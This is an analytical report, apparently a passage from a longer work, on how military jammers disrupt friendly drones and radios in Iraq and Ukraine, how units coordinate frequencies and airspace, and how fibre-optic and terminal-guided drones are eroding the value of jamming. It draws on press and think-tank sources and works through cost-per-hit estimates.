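A friendly jammer interferes with a drone's control signal as much as an enemy jammer of the same power at the same distance. If a pilot is 5 km from his drone and a friendly jammer as powerful as his transmitter is 500 m from it, the jammer is ten times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as his commands. He would need a transmitter 100 times as powerful to match it.

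The drone also sends video to the pilot on a separate channel. A jammer near the pilot can drown out the video and end the flight even if the drone still receives commands.

Depending on its position, a jammer can disrupt friendly drones more than enemy ones. In the table, the jammer is in a front-line trench, with a friendly pilot 5 km behind it and an enemy pilot 5 km in front. All three transmit on the same frequency with equal power.

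| Drone's distance in front of the trench | Noise ÷ signal, friendly drone flying out | Noise ÷ signal, enemy drone flying in |
|---|---|---|
| 4 km | 5 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 km | 9 | 1 |
| 1 km | 36 | 16 |
| 500 m | 121 | 81 |

An enemy drone keeps a usable link until it is halfway to the trench, but a friendly drone never has one on the defender's side of the trench, because the jammer is always closer to it than its pilot is.

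Most trench jammers have a shorter reach than this because they spread their power over many frequencies. If the jammer 500 m from the drone covered 100 channels equally, only a hundredth of its power would fall on the pilot's channel, and the noise there would be only as strong as the signal. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) gives a typical radius of 200 to 300 metres for front-line jammers that transmit in every direction. Jammers that concentrate their power in a beam of 10 to 60 degrees can reach several kilometres, but the crew has to know where the target is.

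A crew can avoid jamming friendly receivers by choosing when to jam, on which frequencies and in which direction. Each choice requires knowing where the friendly and enemy drones are and which frequencies they use. Satellite navigation is harder to protect because its signals come from about 20,000 km away and arrive very weak, so a jammer aimed at drones can also disrupt civilian aircraft and ships.

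### Roadside-bomb jammers in Iraq and Afghanistan

American jammers disrupted American radios on a large scale years before the war in Ukraine. Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan set off many roadside bombs by radio, and American troops carried jammers to block the trigger signal. In January 2007 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which managed these jammers for all the services, asked industry for a device of no more than five pounds that would let jammers and radios work at the same time. Route Fifty's *Counter-IED systems jam tactical comms in Iraq* reports the command's warning that the jammers could cause "loss of all communications" in radios beside them or nearby. The radios also interfered with the jammers badly enough to make them ineffective. The command had just ordered another 3,800 wearable jammers for $79.5 million, or about $21,000 each.

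Route Fifty's *Army can now jam IEDs without disrupting communications* reports that soldiers had been switching off their jammers to talk by radio. Each conversation put them at risk, because roadside bombs were the largest cause of American casualties in Iraq. There is no public count of the bombs that exploded while a jammer was off, which would be needed to measure the harm caused by the interference.

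Drones lost range as well. Wave Farm's *U.S. frequency jamming in Iraq* (2007), which reposts a summary of an Aviation Week article, quotes Lieutenant General Walter Buchanan, the commander of American air forces in the region. He said that a Predator drone flying from Balad, the main American air base in Iraq, risked losing its control link 35 miles out, compared with 120 miles in Afghanistan, where the airwaves were less crowded. If both figures are right, a Predator at Balad could safely cover about a twelfth of the area it could in Afghanistan. Buchanan blamed the many radios and data links as well as the jammers, so not all of this loss counts as electronic fratricide.

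He also described an automatic bomb jammer that "found itself fighting with another smart electronic system" because nobody had coordinated the two. American bomb squads sometimes stopped work while aircraft jammed insurgents' phones and radios. The airborne jamming could disrupt the squads' own jammers, and some feared that the crossed signals might set off a bomb.

The Navy placed electronic warfare specialists in every Army battalion that needed one, and they taught soldiers to sort out the frequencies so that jammers and radios could work at the same time. In March 2007, General William Wallace, the head of the Army's training command, said of this effort that "for the present, it has certainly solved the problem". He based this on having heard no complaints about the jammers during a recent trip to the region.

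Engineers worked on the equipment at the same time. NSWC Dahlgren's *Electromagnetic Environmental Effects*, an issue of a US Navy laboratory's magazine, explains that keeping antennas apart, the usual way to prevent interference, had failed because the vehicles carried too many of them. The Navy had the same problem on its ships, which also pack many transmitters into a small space. Its engineers tested which systems could run together and added the jammers to the software that ships use to plan their frequencies. They also worked with the Army on Blue Force Tracker, a satellite system that shows commanders where friendly vehicles are, and within months the manufacturer had produced a version with a filter against the jammers' noise. The magazine credits this work with saving lives but gives no before-and-after figures.

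Wallace was right to say "for the present", because a year later other American military electronics were disabling the Navy's Silver Fox, a $10,000 scouting drone that flew with convoys, according to StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2008). The drone had not always had this trouble, but the jammers kept changing in response to the enemy, so frequency plans soon went out of date. The same article claims, without giving a source, that certain combinations of airborne jamming could make Patriot missiles launch by themselves during the 1991 Gulf War.

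Just as American forces had learned to run jammers and radios together, some bombs stopped depending on radio. In the same weeks as Wallace's remarks, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that new triggers supplied by Iran used infrared instead. A radio jammer does nothing against an infrared trigger, but it still interferes with the radio in the next vehicle.

### Russia's jamming of its own army

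Russia's first large jamming effort in Ukraine targeted radars and radios more than drones. In the first days of the invasion it disrupted Ukraine's air defences, but it also cut off Russian units from one another. Business Insider quotes a November 2022 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, which found that the loss of communications became a greater threat to the Russian operation than Ukraine's air defence missiles, so Russian electronic warfare units sharply reduced their jamming after two days. RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) also uses the report's phrase "serious electronic fratricide" for this.

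*Electronic Warfare in Ukraine*, from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), concludes that Russia's cutback in jamming allowed Ukrainian air defences to become more effective. Russian aircraft then had to fly low, where short-range missiles inflicted heavy losses on them. Ukraine's air defences might have recovered anyway, since crews were moving and repairing their radars, so it is hard to say how many of these losses to attribute to the jamming. ADBR's *The Russian Army's use of electronic warfare* suggests that Russia also avoided widespread jamming of long-distance radio to protect its own networks, though this is a guess based on how little jamming observers saw.

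Russia later moved many jammers up to the front to stop Ukrainian drones. In February 2023 Mönch, a German defence publisher, reported that Russia had up to ten systems on every 20 km of front and that its army struggled to avoid jamming itself. A RUSI report quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"* counted at least one major system per 10 km. This count is lower, probably because it left out smaller systems. The report found that the systems "tend not to try and deconflict their effects", meaning that their operators tend not to coordinate times, frequencies or areas to keep friendly systems from interfering with each other. The 10,000 drones a month in the headline are Ukraine's losses from every cause, so the figure doesn't show how many Russia brought down by jamming or how many of its own drones it lost.

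### Ukrainian jammers and Ukrainian drones

Ukraine's drones often share frequencies with Russia's. Dimko Zhluktenko, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the journalist Baker that the Shark, a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone, shares frequencies with the Russian Zala. Jamming aimed at a Zala therefore also hits any Shark nearby. He said that more than 60 drones might be in the air over a single mile of front, while a three-mile stretch might have about three large Russian reconnaissance drones. Most drones a soldier hears overhead are therefore not large Russian reconnaissance drones, and many are probably friendly.

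Infantry often cannot tell whether a drone is friendly. Zhluktenko said that frightened soldiers sometimes switch on every frequency their jammer has. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months on a Ukrainian FPV team, similarly found that infantry and vehicle crews with portable jammers switched them on at the sound of any drone (*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, 2025).

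A soldier who hears an FPV drone has seconds to decide whether to jam it. If the drone is hostile and he does nothing, he may die, and if it is friendly and he jams it, another unit loses a drone worth about $500. Jamming is the sensible choice for him even if he thinks the drone is nine times as likely to be friendly as hostile. Calling this "panic" is therefore a little unfair, and training alone is unlikely to stop the practice.

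*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), a RUSI paper based on visits to Ukrainian units, describes aggressive jamming before and during an assault as critical because it protects the assault troops from Russian drones. The jamming also hampers Ukraine's own FPV drones. The better units plan around this by relying more on unguided artillery during this phase and sending their drones against targets further back. Watling warns that without synchronisation "fratricide is inevitable" and can make an operation fail. Units may need to coordinate even within a platoon, since the jammers on its vehicles can cut off its own radios.

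Maksym Skoretsky, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Land Forces, gave the most complete account of jamming that harmed an air defence. According to dev.ua's *The entrepreneur did not warn the military* (2026), a business owner bought powerful jammers and installed them around his site without telling the military. When Shahed-type drones attacked, the jammers blocked the control channels of Ukrainian interceptor drones. Six crews could not launch their interceptors, and a Shahed hit the site.

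The jamming evidently did not stop the Shahed, which can follow a stored route without a pilot and has antennas that resist jamming of satellite navigation. An interceptor drone steered by hand needs its radio link throughout the chase, so the jammer harmed the defender much more than the attacker.

If one Shahed attacked, each of the six crews had one attempt, and each attempt had the 24% chance of success implied by the military's sortie figures, the crews would have had an 81% chance of stopping it without the jamming. At the 60% rate that President Zelensky claimed, the chance would have been over 99%. Both estimates are too high if the attempts would have failed for a shared reason, such as fog, or if several drones attacked. Skoretsky named neither the company nor the date, and the story supports his argument that the military should decide when private jammers operate. But the mechanism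 is ordinary physics, and he had little reason to invent an episode in which his own side's air defence failed.

He added that some civilians mount vehicle jammers on tall towers near factories, believing they will stop long-range drones. These jammers are made to protect a vehicle from FPV drones and reach up to 100 metres.

### How many drones friendly jamming brings down

No army has published a measured rate of losses to its own jamming. The closest equivalent is Jajcay's tally of his team's flights in the Donbas, eastern Ukraine, in 2024 and 2025.

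| Outcome | Share of flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Lost to friendly jamming without warning | about 3% |
| Lost to interference from another drone, friendly or hostile | at least 3% |

The remaining fifth failed for other reasons, such as pilot error or a warhead that did not explode. By this count, Russian jammers brought down about ten times as many of the team's drones as Ukrainian ones did. Jajcay does not say how many flights he counted, but if there were 300, 3% would be nine drones, and chance alone could have put the figure anywhere from about 1% to 6%. Another team next to a more nervous infantry company might have had a very different result.

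Ukraine loses little money when friendly jamming crashes its drones. If this happened to 3% of the roughly 200,000 drones it used each month in 2025, at $500 each, it lost 6,000 drones worth $3 million a month, less than the price of one new Patriot missile.

Friendly jamming probably stopped more missions by keeping drones on the ground than by bringing them down. When Ukrainian jammers operated with warning, Jajcay's team stayed on the ground, sometimes for several hours. His 43% success rate excludes cancelled missions, and he says that including them lowers it to between 20 and 30%. That implies 43 to 115 cancelled missions for every 100 flown. Bad weather, faulty drones and enemy jamming also caused cancellations, and he doesn't give friendly jamming's share. Even if it caused only a tenth of them, it stopped 4 to 12 missions for every 3 drones it brought down.

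Ukrainian News Agency's *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems* gives a far higher figure for Russia. It repeats a claim by Samuel Bendett, an American specialist in Russian drones, reported by Forbes in mid-2024, that about half of Russia's drones fell to Russian jamming before they reached Ukrainian positions. He attributed this to a lack of coordination between drone operators and jamming crews. The article gives no method or sample. Half looks too high for an average, though Russian jamming could well be worse than Ukrainian jamming for friendly drones, given how little Russian crews coordinated. Russian jammers brought down 31% of the flights in Jajcay's tally, even though the jammers came on without warning and his commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where jamming was almost certain. A sector could still lose half its drones if one badly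 placed jammer covered their usual route.

Oleksii Dubynka, a consultant to the Ukrainian charity Come Back Alive, told Ukrainska Pravda that most jammers are "either misused" or harm their own units, for instance by jamming the units' drones. This doesn't show how often jammers harm their own side, because "most" also includes misused jammers, some of which may do nothing, like the ones that soldiers hid inside metal boxes.

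Better figures would be hard to collect. The commander of a Ukrainian jamming company says in Ukrinform's *Electronic Warfare* that his crews cannot be certain that a drone or glide bomb missed because of them. They would be just as unsure whether they had caused the loss of a friendly drone. The unit that lost it would see only a dead video screen, whether the jammer was Russian or Ukrainian. Some of Jajcay's 31% may therefore have been unreported friendly jamming.

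### Sharing time, frequencies and airspace

The simplest remedy is to take turns, with the jamming crew warning the pilots to wait. This prevents crashes, but the defender can't use jammers and drones at the same time, so it loses more flying time the more it jams.

Units can jam enemy drones while flying their own if they divide up the frequencies. The company commander quoted by Ukrinform says neighbouring units need to agree on who suppresses which frequency, because Ukrainian drones are in the sky too. In his company, a command post watches the airspace and orders the jamming, and an intelligence team supplies the enemy drone's frequency so the crew can choose a suitable jammer. Units must revise the plan constantly because Russian operators change channel when they notice the jamming. The commander's medium-range jammers cost about 400,000 hryvnias each, or a little under $10,000.

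The government accelerator Brave1 considers selective jamming the most promising approach. Jamming only the channel that an enemy drone is using leaves other frequencies usable and puts all of the jammer's power on the target. Selective jamming would not have saved a Shark that shared its channel with a Zala.

Units can also divide the airspace. If pilots keep to agreed corridors, jamming crews can avoid jamming in those directions and treat any drone outside them as hostile. Ukraine's closest equivalent is Mission Control, a module in DELTA, the military's digital map of the battlefield. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions* describes how commanders use it to assign areas, plan drone crews' routes and coordinate them with jamming and air defence units. These routes serve much the same purpose as corridors if the jamming crews check them.

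Use of Mission Control has grown quickly. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Mission Control module is now accessible to all DELTA users* gave an early figure of 900 missions a day from over 300 units. In January 2026 the defence minister required every crew to enter its drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the ministry's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* reports that all corps were using the system by the spring and had filed more than 150,000 reports by early March, or roughly 4,000 a day. At 2025 rates Ukraine was using more than 6,500 drones a day, so many flights probably still went unrecorded, unless one report often covered several drones.

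The ministry lists better coordination with electronic warfare among the system's benefits, but it has published no figures on whether friendly jamming has fallen. It mostly describes reporting, which helps commanders count missions. To avoid jamming a friendly drone, crews need the drone's route before it takes off.

The 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Vadym Pliasov on Digitalization and Technology at Radio NV* (2025) describes a centre where the corps combines jamming, air defence, drones and intelligence. The corps says that 90 to 95% of the FPV attacks in its area, up to 400 a day, fail to reach their targets. This figure is self-reported and does not include the corps' own drone losses, so a jammer that grounded every drone in the area, friendly or not, could achieve the same rate.

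### Whether coordination can keep up

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of devices. Ten jammers and 60 drones make 600 pairs that might interfere, and doubling both makes 2,400. People coordinating by radio and telephone cannot manage that many, particularly when the jamming is disrupting their radios, but software could.

Software can coordinate the use of radio frequencies but cannot create more of them. Jajcay reports that as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of channels and sometimes waited half an hour for one. If a sector had five channels and each flight held one for 15 minutes, it could manage 20 flights an hour, so each of 12 teams could fly every 36 minutes. With twice as many teams, each could fly only every 72 minutes, even with perfect coordination. If friendly jamming closed two of the five channels, the original 12 teams would each get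 one flight an hour. Radios that hop between frequencies can fit more drones into the same band, but Jajcay found them rare.

Large jammers are easier to coordinate than small ones because there are few of them, headquarters knows where they are, and trained crews operate them. In 2025 the Ukrainian company Kvertus proposed linking 6,000 jammers and 300 detection systems along the 1,300 km front, so that one operator could control thousands of jammers and switch on only those needed. It estimated that this would cost about $120 million, as much as about 27 Patriot missiles, and had raised a tenth of that by August. Yaroslav Kalinin, who runs a rival firm, argued for connecting the jammers that units already have, using a shared protocol that a military centre now maintains. His approach is probably more realistic, since the army's old jammers would otherwise operate outside the new network.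 Both companies sell equipment that would benefit from the plan they prefer.

Small portable jammers are much harder to coordinate. Soldiers carry them, vehicles have them, and businesses buy them without permission. Connecting them all to a network would let a headquarters keep them off when a friendly drone passes, but it would take control away from the person a hostile drone might kill. A more acceptable design might warn the soldier that the drone overhead is friendly and leave the decision to him. That would require every friendly drone to appear in the system within seconds and without mistakes.

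Trained people are also scarce, as they were in Iraq. The American remedy there depended on a specialist in each battalion that needed one, and the enemy did not fill the same frequencies with its own drones. Anatolii Khrapchynskyi of Piranha Tech, a Ukrainian jammer manufacturer, says that people can learn to use such a system in six days, but that the military has no way of training them on the scale it needs. Come Back Alive gives jammers only to units with qualified staff, which is sensible for a charity, but an army under attack can hardly leave its other units unprotected.

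Coordination can work in well-run units. Near the Belarusian border, the brigade that Laichter and Moroziuk visited runs a jammer as part of Kyiv's layered defence, alongside aircraft that shoot down Russian drones. The brigade's maps show that the drones began to avoid the position after the jammer arrived. Withington, an electronic warfare analyst quoted in their article, says that "any advantage you get is temporary".

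The longer-term problem is that attackers are using terminal guidance and fibre-optic cables to do without the radio links that jammers disrupt, much as Iraqi bomb makers turned to infrared. Suppose a defender's jammers stop 31 of every 100 attacking drones and bring down 3 of every 100 friendly ones, as in Jajcay's tally. If both sides fly equal numbers, jamming stops more attacking drones than friendly ones until about nine in ten attackers no longer need radio. Even then jamming may be worthwhile, because a drone that hits a trench does far more than $500 of damage. But jamming grounds friendly drones for just as long however few attackers it stops, so at some point a commander would do better to leave the jammers off and send up interceptors.

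## Front-line reports on drones that need no radio link

When jamming stops working, the defender loses one of its cheapest defenses. If a $10,000 front-line jammer brings down 200 drones before it breaks or the enemy destroys it, the defender spends $50 per drone. Shooting down the same drones with $2,300 interceptor drones that hit 60% of the time would cost about $3,800 each. Against a $500 FPV drone, the cost-exchange ratio would rise from 0.1 to nearly 8. The real increase could be larger, because an interceptor built to chase Shaheds may not reach an FPV drone in time.

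Losing jamming would do less harm against long-range drones. If a defence stops 45 of 100 Gerans with $300,000 of interceptor drones and another 45 by jamming, it would have to spend $600,000 to stop the same number without jamming, still far less than the price of the Gerans. Using $1 million missiles for the extra 45 would cost about $50 million.

### How much jamming still stops

The highest claim appears in the 7th Air Assault Corps' *95% of enemy drones neutralized by EW systems* (2025), a short statement for the day that honours Ukraine's electronic warfare specialists. It says the corps suppresses up to 95% of enemy drones by electronic warfare, but gives no counts or method. The corps has also given 90 to 95% as the share of FPV attacks that fail for any reason, so the two figures may be one statistic described two ways. As a share of all drones, 95% is hard to believe, because experts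 cited three months later in Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2025) estimated that only 70 to 80% of drones were radio-controlled and open to jamming.

Ihor Shutyi, who commands a jamming company in Ukraine's 56th Brigade, gives a much bleaker account in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*. In early 2024, jamming still made hostile drones drop in front of his drivers' pickups. Russia then spread its drones over more frequencies. A vehicle that had needed one jamming module needed four or five by that summer and seven by the autumn, more than a pickup's generator could power. The cost of jamming was rising before Russia's cable-controlled drones arrived in large numbers at the end of the year. Despite the headline, Shutyi expects jammers to become like helmets, which sometimes save a life but guarantee nothing.

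Jamming still works well against drones that depend on a link. Laichter and Moroziuk describe a unit that exploits the way some drones turn back when they lose their signal. By switching its jammer on and off, the unit can keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel.

The best-known figure for the share of Russia's long-range drones lost to electronic warfare is 45%. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) takes it from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, which compared two nights. On 2 October 2024 Ukraine's air force shot down 78 of 105 drones and listed 23 (22%) as lost to electronic warfare. Two months later it shot down 52 of 110 and listed 50 (45%) as lost. The total share stopped fell slightly, from 96% to 93%. But the air force shot down 26 fewer drones on the second night, which would have saved at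 least $26 million if each shootdown had needed a $1 million missile.

Some of those 50 drones were lost for reasons other than jamming. In Obozrevatel's *Locationally lost drone* (2024), an air force spokesman said a "lost" drone may also have malfunctioned or run out of fuel. The December total included cheap decoys, which probably fail more often than armed drones.

Russia then upgraded the Geran, including its antennas. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that versions from late 2024 onwards were harder to disrupt. In *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, Anokhin (2026) counts a drone as a hit if Ukraine did not list it as stopped. Hits rose from about 3% of launches in January and February 2025 to 17% in December. At $35,000 per drone, the attacker's cost per hit fell from about $1.2 million to $203,000.

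Jamming's share of that change is unknown. Anokhin attributes the change partly to the new antennas, live video links and targets closer to the front, but considers the constant flow of drones the most important cause. His figures for single nights only partly support this, since fewer than 10% of drones got through in each of December's three largest attacks. A steady flow could still wear down the defence over weeks.

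Ukraine's interception rate had mostly recovered by the following spring. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 1,473 of 1,567 drones, or 94%, on 13 and 14 May 2026. Interceptor drones shot down about 30%, so jamming, guns and missiles together stopped at most 64%. Electronic warfare reportedly stopped nearly half the Gerans on some nights in early 2026, which suggests that jamming on its best nights worked about as well as in late 2024. But Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. This is some evidence that jamming has become less effective.

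### Control through a cable

A fibre-optic drone's cable unwinds from a spool and carries commands and video as light, so radio detectors cannot find the signal and jammers cannot block it. But the cable adds weight, can snag or break, and makes sharp turns harder.

Shutyi says that Ukrainian troops at first dismissed these drones as expensive and clumsy. During Russia's operations in its own Kursk region in the winter of 2025, the drones overwhelmed Ukraine's supply routes, and his jammers could not stop them. By spring, Russian FPV drones were reaching 10 km into Ukrainian-held territory, up from 3 km a few months earlier. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives the typical range as 15 to 25 km.

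Fibre-optic cable was cheap until 2026, but sources disagree widely about how much the price then rose. Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones* reports that the average Chinese price rose from $2.33 to $5.83 per kilometre in a year. Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones* reports a rise from $4 or $5 per kilometre to $20 and sometimes $30. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool went from about $300 to $2,500, or $50 per kilometre. Grade, date and dealers' margins probably explain much of the difference. According to dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense updated the drone procurement mechanism*, Ukraine's defence ministry said prices had changed by a factor of two to six, and it now lets manufacturers adjust their contracts to match.

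Data centres and several wars are competing for the same fibre. Russia and Ukraine together use 50 to 60 million kilometres of fibre a year, according to the technology news site 404 Media. That is enough for 2.5 to 3 million flights at 20 km per drone, and would cost $1 billion to $1.2 billion at $20 per kilometre.

Fibre-optic drones remain in use despite their higher price. In May the Kyiv Independent reported that the price was making mass use harder for Russia, which had invested heavily in cable, and that Ukraine depended on cable much less. But Ukraine had already delivered 92% of the previous year's total of fibre-optic drones in under four months, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that by September they made up 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from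 about a fifth, though the Guard may not be typical of the whole army. In November Russia was also increasing its use of fibre-optic Molniya drones, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

The remaining defences are physical. Chapple's *'Smart Barbed Wire'* describes a fence-like device that Ukraine is using to snag and cut the cables, but gives no success rate. Microwave weapons can disable the drone itself but are still being tested. Shutyi recommends shooting down the small reconnaissance drones that find targets for attack drones, which works however the attack drones receive their commands.

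### Terminal guidance

A drone with terminal guidance needs a radio link until the pilot has marked a target. According to DroneXL, the drone then flies the last 100 to 1,000 metres on its own. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* reports 400 to 500 metres for the TFL-1, a module that Ukrainian units use. Since most front-line jammers reach only 200 to 300 metres, the pilot can often mark the target before the drone enters the jammed area.

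The most quoted estimate of the benefit comes from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). She found that guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that a unit needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She bases these figures on agreement among several people from Ukrainian military organisations and companies, and some of the companies sell the software. She reports no trial or count of flights.

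The estimate has other problems. Bondar says that guidance makes success three to four times as likely, which fits a starting rate of 20% but not 10%. She also gives a success rate of 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots flying by hand, who would gain much less from guidance. A guided drone tends to hit within a "reasonable radius", which might disable a tank without destroying it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million in all, so the early users may have been unusually good units with carefully chosen targets.

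Jajcay's tally of his FPV team's flights provides a rough check on Bondar's range. The team hit its target on 43% of flights and lost about 37% to jamming and other interference. If guidance had turned every one of those lost flights into a hit, the success rate would have been 80%, the top of the range. Guidance cannot save a drone that loses its link before the pilot has marked a target, though software can correct some pilot errors. An average of 70% is therefore possible, but 80% looks optimistic.

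Reports from users are more mixed. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (July 2026) followed a Ukrainian crew flying the HX-2, an attack drone with AI targeting from the German company Helsing. The motor failed on the first launch attempt, and the crew later gave up the mission because of cloud. An HX-2 hit a truck on the next deployment, in better weather. The commander said the drone could pick out targets for him to confirm but could not tell whether a target was already destroyed, and that it was still vulnerable to jamming. Helsing said too few HX-2s had flown at the front to judge their performance. The company's older HF-1 did poorly at first but has since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk, according to the unit's senior sergeant.

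Even 50% is a large improvement on the first attempts. In early 2024, Breaking Defense found that neither side's AI-aided drones had had a measurable effect after more than four months of front-line testing. It cited an analysis suggesting that Russia had switched off the guidance on its Lancet attack drone. By May 2025, Russia was testing a drone that navigated without satellites, and Ukrainian observers had seen it in groups of two to six, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* (2025).

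### What the hit rate does to the attacker's costs

The table applies the cost-per-hit formula, A ÷ L, with the success rate in place of the leak rate. It assumes a $500 radio-controlled drone and adds $100 for a guidance module, the top of the $50 to $100 range that one manufacturer quoted to Bondar. Fibre-optic drones have no published success rate, so the 60% used for them is a guess.

| Drone | Price | Success rate | Cost per hit |
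|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled, Bondar's low figure | $500 | 10% | $5,000 |
| Radio-controlled, Bondar's high figure | $500 | 20% | $2,500 |
| Radio-controlled, Jajcay's team | $500 | 43% | about $1,160 |
| Terminal guidance, cautious figure | $600 | 50% | $1,200 |
| Terminal guidance, Bondar's low figure | $600 | 70% | about $860 |
| Terminal guidance, Bondar's high figure | $600 | 80% | $750 |
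| Fibre-optic, 20 km at $5 per km | $600 | 60% | $1,000 |
| Fibre-optic, 20 km at $20 per km | $900 | 60% | $1,500 |
| Fibre-optic, 50 km spool at $2,500 | $3,000 | 60% | $5,000 |

By Bondar's figures, guidance cuts the cost per hit by a factor of three to seven. For a team as good as Jajcay's, which succeeds 43% of the time without guidance, it saves about a quarter if the success rate rises to 70% and nothing if it rises only to 50%. The module adds a fifth to the price, so it saves money only if it raises the success rate by more than a fifth, which for Jajcay's team means to above about 52%. Fibre at the old price was nearly as good a buy as guidance. At the 2026 price, a long cable makes sense mainly against valuable targets or where radio drones hardly ever get through.

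The attacker also saves pilots and time. A crew that needs one or two flights per target instead of eight or nine can attack about five times as many targets in a day, which matters more to most units than saving a few thousand dollars.

The defender's costs rise by much more than the attacker's fall. Suppose 100 radio-controlled drones produce 15 hits and 100 guided ones produce 75. To get back to 15 hits, the defence would have to destroy 80 of the guided drones before they reached their targets. At about $3,800 per kill, this would cost about $307,000, roughly five times the $60,000 cost of the drones. The defence would still pass the damage-averted test, because each prevented hit would cost it about $5,100, and a hit on a vehicle or an occupied trench usually does far more harm than that. But an army that had relied on jammers would need thousands of interceptors and the crews to fly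 them.

### Guidance for the defender's interceptors

The same software can steer an interceptor drone, which would relieve the shortage of skilled pilots. In DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose companies make cameras and guidance modules, said that Ukrainian interceptors still lacked the artificial intelligence of the American Merops and that pilots were chasing Shaheds by hand. By December 2025 his module could detect and track a Shahed well in tests, according to Kryzhanivska, but its guidance was only moving towards evaluation in operational conditions.

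The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reported that in late March 2026 Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, was still asking for more interceptors with automatic guidance. Some are now in service, but there is no public count of them and no published comparison with hand-flown ones.

In February 2026 Ukraine's interceptors destroyed about 24 drones per 100 sorties. If a guidance module doubled that rate, the highest estimate of the cost per kill would fall from $16,800 to roughly $8,400 plus the price of the module. The saving would help but not be decisive, because Ukraine was already paying less per kill than the price of a Geran. The extra capacity would matter more, because the same 6,300 sorties would have destroyed about 3,000 drones instead of 1,500.

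Guidance would also make interceptors less vulnerable to friendly jamming. Once locked on, a guided interceptor could finish the attack without its radio link, though it would still need the link to take off and find the target.

### What is in service in late 2026

| Capability | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fibre-optic FPV drones | In mass use on both sides |
| Terminal guidance on FPV drones | Common on Ukrainian drones, but the exact share is unknown; Russian numbers are unclear |
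| Camera navigation on long-range drones | In use on both sides |
| Interceptors with an automatic final approach | In limited service alongside hand-flown ones |
| Target selection without an operator | Experimental, with at least one fatal Russian attack |
| Swarms | Small coordinated groups; no documented large swarm |

Simple autonomous functions have spread first. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that machine learning is easier to put on drones for narrow, predictable tasks that need little computing power, such as following a marked object. Choosing a target among many objects is harder, and a mistake can kill civilians. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the present stage "task-level autonomy".

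Swarms remain the furthest from routine use. Bondar found only small experiments in early 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, took the Russian groups of two to six drones as a sign of onboard swarm software, but Colonel Pavlenko's denial contradicts this. Rozouvan reports that Pavlenko also said Russia struggles to use more than ten piloted drones at once against a distant area. The two men probably disagree about definitions as much as facts, since a group of six could share information without coordinating its attack. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, interviewed the software developer Swarmer and found clear progress, but nobody was willing to predict when swarms would arrive.

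### Whether autonomy favours the attacker

In DroneXL's view, the Pentagon has already decided that jammers will lose their value once terminal guidance is standard. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force requested $580 million for research in 2027, up from $6.5 million, and in May 2026 the Pentagon awarded a contract worth up to $500 million for interceptors. This spending is weak evidence about jamming, since drone attacks on American troops would have pushed up spending on every kind of defence.

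An attacker can get past the defender's cheapest weapon with a $100 module, and the defender then has to buy, launch and guide something for every drone it wants to stop. In a 2026 study of Ukraine's air defence for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre, Terzi and Khomovska argue that an attacker can almost always send more weapons than the defender can afford to stop. Autonomy adds to that advantage if it also makes each weapon more likely to hit.

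Evidence from long-range drones supports the opposing view that the defender can buy the same chips and cameras. Camera navigation helps Ukraine's own drones cross a belt of Russian jamming about 60 km wide along the border. Yet Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reports that the success rate of the FP-1, one of Ukraine's main long-range models, went through a "long and steep decline" before showing signs of recovery in June 2026. Resisting jamming did not protect it from Russia's other countermeasures. Russia's propeller-driven Gerans also fared badly that spring, when Ukraine stopped about 95% of Russia's drones.

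Each view seems right for a different part of the war. Shaheds never needed pilots, so autonomy adds less to them, while defenders could gain a lot from interceptors that don't need expert pilots. At the front, defenders relied heavily on jamming, and cables and onboard guidance are making it ineffective before a cheap replacement exists. To match a $600 guided drone on cost, an interceptor with a 60% kill probability would have to cost no more than $360, about the price of the cheapest radio-controlled FPV drone.

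## Friendly fire, falling debris and disrupted civilian services

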